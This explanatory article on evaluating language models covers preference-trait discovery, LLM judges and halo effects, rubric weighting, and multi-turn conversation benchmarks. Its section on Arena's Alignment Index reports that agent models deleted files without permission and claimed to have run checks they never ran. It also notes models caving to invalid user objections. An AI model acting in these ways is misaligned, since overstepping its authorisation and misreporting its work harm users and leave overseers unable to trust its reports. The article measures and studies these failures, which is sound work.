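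On Chatbot Arena votes, the method found that Llama-3-70B was funnier than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, used more examples and more bold or italic text, and was more willing to give controversial answers. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus commented more on ethics and on their own limitations. These traits predicted which model wrote an answer 80 percent of the time but predicted the vote only 61 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. They still did better than a list of ten common traits that GPT-4o had written in advance.

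The gap between 80 and 61 percent has at least two possible explanations. Voters may not care about many of the traits that distinguish the models, or they may disagree about them. If half the voters choose the funnier answer and half the more serious one, every vote depends on humour, but knowing which answer is funnier doesn't help predict any of them. A trait with no average effect can therefore matter a great deal to a particular user.

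Dunlap and colleagues also checked VibeCheck against human judgments. In an earlier study, 200 annotators had compared human answers with ChatGPT's and reported ten differences. VibeCheck found most of them, including ChatGPT's more formal tone and longer answers. The two it missed were that ChatGPT takes questions literally, while people notice what the questioner may really want to know, and that ChatGPT may make up facts. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o is bad at noticing weaknesses that GPT models share. The second omission is serious for someone choosing a model, since invented facts probably matter more than tone.

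*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) looks for a short list of rules that would reproduce a set of votes. A language model proposes rules such as "choose the more concise answer". The software groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, tests how well each rule predicts the votes and discards the poor ones. The aim is to find the list c that makes agreement as high as possible with no more than n rules:

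maximise agreement(original votes, votes predicted with c), subject to |c| ≤ n

Agreement is the share of votes that a language model matches when it judges with these rules. The limit on the number of rules keeps the list readable, since a very long list could describe the votes one by one.

High agreement does not prove that voters used the rules. In many sets of answers, "choose the longer answer" and "choose the more detailed answer" would predict nearly the same votes, a problem that length corrections also face.

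*Feedback Forensics* (2025) turns this kind of analysis into a toolkit for measuring what it calls a model's personality, which includes traits such as politeness. Language models label which of two answers has more of a trait. The software then compares those labels with people's choices, to see which traits people reward, or with the models' names, to see which traits each model has. The study applies the toolkit to votes from Chatbot Arena and two other preference collections, MultiPref and PRISM, and to models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. It also compares the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick. The comparison doesn't show which version is better, but it could have shown leaderboard readers how the highly ranked version differed from the one available to download.

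*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) derives traits from the answers instead of first asking a language model to guess them. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, then subtracts one list from the other in each pair of answers. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, learns to describe each difference with a few features from a larger set. A language model then reads examples of each feature and names it.

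Across seven preference datasets, a small number of features captured most of the information about people's choices that less transparent models could extract. Preferences varied by dataset. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while raters in two other datasets disliked them. Chatbot Arena's voters tended to reject refusals, often in favour of toxic answers, which matches EvalTree's findings on its branch of sensitive prompts. Because two independent methods produced this result, it is less likely to come from how either one sorts its data.

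### Written summaries of a model

A list of twelve grades or fifty features can still be hard to interpret. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to describe in ordinary prose how another model behaves on a particular skill or topic. The describing model reads the other model's answers in batches and revises its summary as it goes, without human supervision. A summary might be that a model sets up algebra problems well but makes sign errors in long calculations.

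Fluent summaries can be wrong, so Yang and colleagues tested them in three ways. They tested whether summaries were specific by giving a language model two summaries and two unnamed models' answers to a set of questions, and asking it to match each summary to the right model. They tested whether summaries were faithful by having a judge compare models using only the summaries, and checking whether the resulting ratings agreed with ratings based on the models' actual performance. People also rated how clear and relevant the summaries were.

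The first test alone would not be enough. A summary saying only that a model begins every answer with "Certainly!" could be enough to identify the model every time, but it would contain nothing about the model's algebra. Such a summary would fail the second test, because a judge could not use it to rank models by skill. A summary could still pass both tests without making clear how common a fault is. A tutor would want to know whether "sometimes loses track of signs" means 2 percent of problems or 30 percent.

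### Arena's Alignment Index

These methods mostly examine written answers, but an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, can write a pleasant report after doing something harmful. On October 8, 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations did better than older ones. But even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not.

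A user who reads only the agent's final message can't tell that a claimed check never happened, so an ordinary vote could reward the false claim. The session's record can show that the check is missing. There are also enough sessions to measure fairly rare failures. If the sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300. A measured failure rate of 1 percent would then have a standard error of 0.17 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from a rate of 2 percent.

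How much to trust the scores depends on who or what labels the sessions. At five minutes each, people would need 7,500 hours to read them all, so a language model probably does at least the first sorting. Some labels are easy to verify, such as whether the record contains a test run. It is harder to decide whether a user who asked the model to "clean up this folder" had authorised a particular action. An LLM labeller may also be lenient towards models from its own family. In September 2026, Arena itself reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70 percent more often than people do. Having people label a sample of sessions without knowing the model's name would show whether such leniency affects this index.

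If the index counts only failures, it also misses how usable an agent is. An agent that asks permission before every step will seldom take an unauthorised action, but it may be too tiresome to use. And if one score covers several kinds of failure, it won't show which kind a model is prone to. A programmer with good backups may care much more about tests that never ran than about deleted files.

### When every grade follows one impression

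A judge's general impression of an answer can still affect every grade when the judge is asked to score each trait separately. This halo effect may explain why style scores almost perfectly matched overall scores in Feuer and colleagues' experiment.

The resulting profile can be misleading. Suppose an answer deserves a 5 for readability and a 1 for accuracy, and the judge's general impression of it is a 4. If each grade is three quarters general impression and one quarter the trait itself, the judge gives 4.25 for readability and 3.25 for accuracy. The four-point difference shrinks to one, so a badly wrong answer looks only slightly inaccurate.

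FLASK's results are some evidence that GPT-4 doesn't just repeat one overall impression of each model. If it did, the gaps between models would be about the same on every skill, but they were large on some skills and small on others, and people's grades followed a similar pattern. However, FLASK grades different skills on different prompts. It grades logical correctness mainly on prompts where logic matters, and a model that is bad at those problems will get low grades even from a judge that can't separate logic from style within a single answer. The profile may therefore be accurate about how models do on different kinds of task but unreliable about the traits of their answers.

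BiGGen Bench gives the judge something more definite to look for. The judging prompt in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* explicitly forbids grading by "any general impression", but a judge may not obey that instruction. This 2026 study examines the related question of whether judges follow a rubric's wording or their habits about what numbers mean. If a rubric makes 1 the best grade and 5 the worst, a judge that follows the wording should reverse its grades, while one that relies on habit will keep giving high numbers to good answers.

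HealthBench's yes-or-no items leave less room for the judge's general impression of an answer to affect the score. Whether an answer asks about blood thinners has little to do with how elegant it is. A tester can also ask about each item in a separate request, so that the judge's verdict on one can't influence the next, although this costs more and the judge still sees the whole answer. A general impression can still affect verdicts on items about tone or empathy.

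The most direct way to check whether a judge grades traits separately is to change one trait and see which grades change. If someone inserts a false date into a clear answer, the accuracy grade should fall and the readability grade should not. If both fall, the judge is not separating the two. The experiments that added errors to answers or changed their tone recorded how the overall result changed, but the same edits could test every criterion in a rubric.

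Grades for different traits can also rise and fall together because the traits themselves are correlated. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, in six groups that include honesty, safety and willingness to accept human correction. An AI judge scored the results, and the researchers checked its scores against human judges. One general factor explained a substantial part of the variation in scores.

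If a model scores well on several behaviours, its developers may have worked on all of them at once, as they may with mathematics and coding, or its writing style may raise all the judge's scores. Agreement between the judge and people can't fully settle which explanation is right, because people also form general impressions. A better test would be to train a model to change one behaviour and check whether the judge's scores for the others stay the same.

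### Who chooses the criteria and their weights

A judge using a rubric can apply only the criteria in it, even if it applies them perfectly. HealthBench's priorities come from physicians, who are well placed to recognize the danger of a headache after a fall but may care less than patients do about a cold tone. A rubric also gives no credit for a good idea that its writers didn't foresee, and no penalty for an invented drug dose unless an item covers it. Pairwise comparison has an advantage because a judge without a fixed list of criteria can still consider qualities or errors that nobody anticipated.

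Language models now also write rubrics, as GPT-4 already did for FLASK's hardest prompts. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) addresses how to tell whether such rubrics are good. If the same model writes the rubric and grades the answers, a quality it tends to overlook may be missing from both the rubric and the grading.

The weights affect the score as much as the list of items does. If the same items carried different points, the two answers about the mother's headache would no longer tie.

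| Weights | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Original points | 68% | 68% |
| Every item counts equally | 60% | 80% |
| Urgent medical attention counts three times as much | 80% | 41% |

The answers haven't changed, and the judge has made no mistake. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) proposes weighting criteria by importance, which is sensible here because urgent care should count for more than plain language. But adding up the weighted points produces a single overall score again.

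A good reply to this objection is that a rubric puts the weights in writing, whereas in a single preference the judge's weights are hidden and perhaps different on every prompt. If the benchmark publishes the result for each item, a clinic can triple the weight of emergencies and recalculate the ranking without running any new tests. It can also set a minimum score on emergencies, so that clear writing can't make up for missing one.

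In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as people's preferences. Voters often can't check accuracy, and VibeCheck's search missed it. Comparing a model's rank on this leaderboard with its rank by votes alone can show whether its popularity comes with accurate answers, which neither ranking can show by itself.

Developers can also train for separate criteria. In October 2026, Arena described a method for training image generators on a combination of five million votes and explicit rubric scores, which raised one model to second place on its live ranking. Voters evidently liked the results, so combining the rubric with votes worked well there. But if a chat model's developer trains on a benchmark's published items, the model may learn to ask every worried caller about blood thinners, even one with a sprained ankle. Testing the model on new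 prompts, with criteria the developer has not seen, could show whether it had learned when the question matters.

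## What two-turn conversations leave out

A rubric can only show what is wrong with the answers a benchmark collects, and most of those come at the start of a conversation. AlpacaEval collects one answer per instruction, Arena-Hard-Auto excludes multi-turn conversations, and MT-Bench stops after the second question. People often go on for longer, adding a condition they forgot, going back to an earlier draft or questioning something the model said. A model that writes excellent first answers may handle these later requests badly.

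### The second turn on MT-Bench

MT-Bench's second question builds on the model's first answer, so the judge has to know what that answer was. For comparisons between two models, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* first put the two turns in separate prompts, but GPT-4 had trouble locating the earlier answers and sometimes misjudged the second turn as a result. The paper then switched to a single prompt that contained both complete conversations, with two questions and four answers, and told the judge to focus on the second question. This made such mistakes much less common.

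The published score averages the grades from both turns, so it can hide a sharp fall between them. Here are two invented models.

| Model | First turn | Second turn | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| B | 7.2 | 6.8 | 7.0 |

Model A is better for single questions, and model B is better for revising a draft. Vicuna-13B's real score also hides a drop of 0.85 points between the first and second turns.

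A model may get a lower grade on the second turn because the question is harder, as with the rewrite of the Hawaii blog post, and not because it loses track of the conversation. Comparing models on the same questions partly avoids this problem. The human raters preferred Claude and GPT-3.5 more often on the second turn than on the first. Their answers may not have improved, since a win rate also rises when the other models get worse. But if both turns measured the same thing, the win rates should have stayed about the same.

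### Longer conversations with a fixed history

*MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a test with 1,388 dialogues and 4,208 turns, about three per dialogue. GPT-4 wrote the dialogues, and the researchers kept only those that all five human reviewers approved. The 13 tasks include remembering an earlier detail, coping with a change of topic and asking about an unclear request. GPT-4 grades every answer from 1 to 10, with separate guidelines for each task.

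The score for a dialogue is its lowest grade, because one bad answer can ruin a conversation. Grades of 9, 9 and 2 give a score of 2, while their average would be 6.7. On a sample of 100 dialogues, this method agreed with human experts 87 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for averaging. But in longer dialogues, the judge has more chances to give a low grade by mistake.

Two of the tasks test how a model responds when the user objects to its answer. Llama-2-7B scored 8.45 when the objection was valid and 4.97 when it was not, while GPT-4 scored 9.36 and 9.52. Llama-2-7B may have given in to most objections, whether or not they were valid, and a test with only valid objections would not have revealed this.

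Each model in this test receives a prepared history of good answers in place of its own earlier ones, so that every model faces the same conversation. On three tasks, grades rose from turn to turn, which Bai and colleagues attribute to models copying the pattern of the prepared answers. They checked this with one small model, ChatGLM3-6B, on two tasks. Its grades rose with the prepared history but fell when it continued from its own answers, because its mistakes accumulated. A fixed history can therefore make a model appear to improve over a conversation in which it would otherwise get worse.

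Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, also used prepared histories, but had models answer only the final message. The test has 273 conversations of up to ten turns, in four categories:

- **Instruction retention:** following a rule from the first message throughout the conversation.
- **Inference memory:** using an earlier detail without a reminder. In one example, a user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy while looking for a restaurant and later asks for dessert recipes.
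- **Version editing:** returning to an earlier version of a text or plan and changing it.
- **Self-coherence:** not contradicting earlier answers just to agree with the user.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 41.4 percent of the conversations, and GPT-4o passed 12.5 percent, although leading models had near-perfect scores on MT-Bench. These figures don't show how often the models fail in real conversations, because the researchers kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed it. The average for those six could therefore hardly exceed 50 percent, and it was 23 percent. The researchers found no link between the number of turns and the pass rate, but their selection may have hidden one by removing short conversations that most models handled well.

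When GPT-4o or Claude judged answers by reading the whole conversation, it agreed with human raters only 37 percent of the time. People failed about 77 percent of the answers, so a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with them far more often. The model judges must have passed more than half of the answers that people failed. The researchers then had people write a yes-or-no question for each conversation, such as whether any of the recipes contains nuts. With that question, the judge needed to read only the final answer, and its agreement with people rose to 94 percent.

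### The same task at once and in pieces

To measure how much a conversation hurts a model's performance, a tester has to give it the same task with and without the conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, did this by splitting instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds one fact per turn. A model that has been given only the rate and the target may answer three hours. The right answer is five hours, because 8 snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

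Each of 15 models received about 600 instructions in three forms: the original, the original split into pieces but sent in one message, and one piece per turn. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The researchers repeated each test ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Most scoring relied on correct answers or reference texts rather than an LLM judge's preferences. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's average scores.

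| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Elementary mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39 percent when the pieces came one at a time. With all the pieces in one message, models kept 95 percent of their original scores, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Models even had an advantage in the split version, because they could answer after every turn and the researchers counted their best attempt.

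"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" suggests that when facts arrive over several messages, models answer too early, fill in missing facts with guesses and then stick to their wrong answers. Repeating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 90.9 it reached when the same pieces were given in a single message.

### Loss of ability and loss of reliability

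A lower average can mean that a model can no longer do a task, or that it now succeeds less consistently. Laban and colleagues separate the two with the scores S from the ten runs of each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Suppose a model's scores on an instruction normally range from 70 to 95. If they drop to between 40 and 65, the model has lost aptitude. If they range from 30 to 95, it can still do as well as before but is less reliable. In the experiment, aptitude fell by 16 percent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell from 83 to 71 on good runs and from 70 to 20 on bad ones.

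These measures probably make the loss of ability look smaller than it is. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, and a model that passes two runs out of ten on those gets an aptitude of 100, so its success rate could fall from 95 to 20 percent without much change in aptitude. The average is more relevant than the best runs for someone who asks once.

Making the model less random doesn't solve the problem. The researchers lowered the temperature, a setting for how much chance affects word choice, from 1 to 0. GPT-4o's unreliability on whole instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points. In split conversations it fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, because a small difference in an early answer can change the rest of the conversation.

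Two turns can be enough to cause the loss. Laban and colleagues split 31 complex instructions into between two and eight pieces, and GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with the whole instruction to 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. MT-Bench could therefore have detected this weakness, but its first question is usually a complete request and its second asks for something further, so a model usually doesn't have to combine two parts of one request. When the researchers tried a translation task that models could complete a few sentences at a time, neither of the two models they tested did clearly worse when they received the task in pieces.

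### Newer models still lose ground

The drop appears to have shrunk but is still large. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test with newer models and found an average loss of 33 percent instead of 39. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 percent. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the article describes the 33 percent as a loss relative to giving the model all the pieces in one message. By that measure, the older models lost about 36 percent.

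Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested old and new models together in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. When instructions were split across turns instead of given whole, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points on a 100-point scale, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok had the highest score with whole instructions but not the smallest loss. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original experiment, which used different settings, so it can be misleading to compare a new model's loss with an older model's loss from another study.

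Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier replies mislead it. They replaced those replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write the final answer again. On pass-or-fail tasks, this turned 51 percent of failures into successes but 15 percent of successes into failures. Some results would have changed anyway on a rerun. The average gain over all tasks was only 2.7 points, and DeepSeek V3.2 did much worse without its earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found that removing earlier replies partly restored accuracy on split mathematics problems.

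The loss is smaller in some kinds of conversation. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split multi-step factual questions and tested ten models. Answer quality fell by 17 percent when the models relied on memory, and by 11.7 percent when they could search documents using everything the user had said so far. Training may also help. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), small open models largely closed the gap after training on their own answers to complete instructions.

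Scores on MultiChallenge have risen much more. Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard lists Muse Spark at 75.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 71.4, compared with 41.4 for the best model in the original study. The figures are not strictly comparable, since Scale changed the judge and revised 54 tasks in February 2026. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) reports a top score of 82 percent for recalling the user's details, but only 57.5 for editing earlier versions.

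First answers can also exaggerate the differences between models. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test with real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5 scored 75.2 on first questions and GPT-4o scored 58.2. By the third question, GPT-5's lead had shrunk from 17.0 points to 8.8. Follow-up questions may be harder, so the change can't be attributed to conversation alone. Still, a patient with several questions would gain less from choosing GPT-5 than the first scores suggest.

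### Simulated users, fixed histories and long transcripts

The simulated users in the split-instruction test never change their minds or give up, and they always provide every fact in the end, so Laban and colleagues think losses with real users are probably larger. But real users may also state most of their request at the start, or notice a wrong answer and explain what the model missed, which could make the losses smaller. In the 2026 conference version, Laban and colleagues call the experiment a "controlled underspecification stress test" and not a measurement of natural dialogue. They also left out creative writing, so the 39 percent can't be used to adjust a score from AlpacaEval or MT-Bench.

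Real conversations are a better guide to the problems users meet. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) identified six recurring kinds of failure in anonymised conversations from a working product, then wrote new tasks based on them. It also checked these categories against 2,000 other conversations, but those came from a pool already filtered for likely problems, so they can't show how often conversations fail overall.

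MultiChallenge uses a fixed history, so a model has to continue from whatever another model said, even where a good model might have asked about allergies before suggesting a restaurant. The test measures how well the model handles that situation, not whether it would have avoided it. Li and colleagues' replays have the same limit, because a real user would have reacted differently to a model that only said "Acknowledged".

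Judges also need to see the right part of a long transcript. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of models that use tools, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7 percent on opening requests to 68.6 percent on the second follow-up. But the judge could not see the tool results from earlier requests, so it may have treated correctly reused information as unsupported. With MultiChallenge's yes-or-no questions, the judge doesn't need a long transcript, but it checks only one thing, so a dessert recipe can pass for being nut-free even if the oven temperature is wrong.
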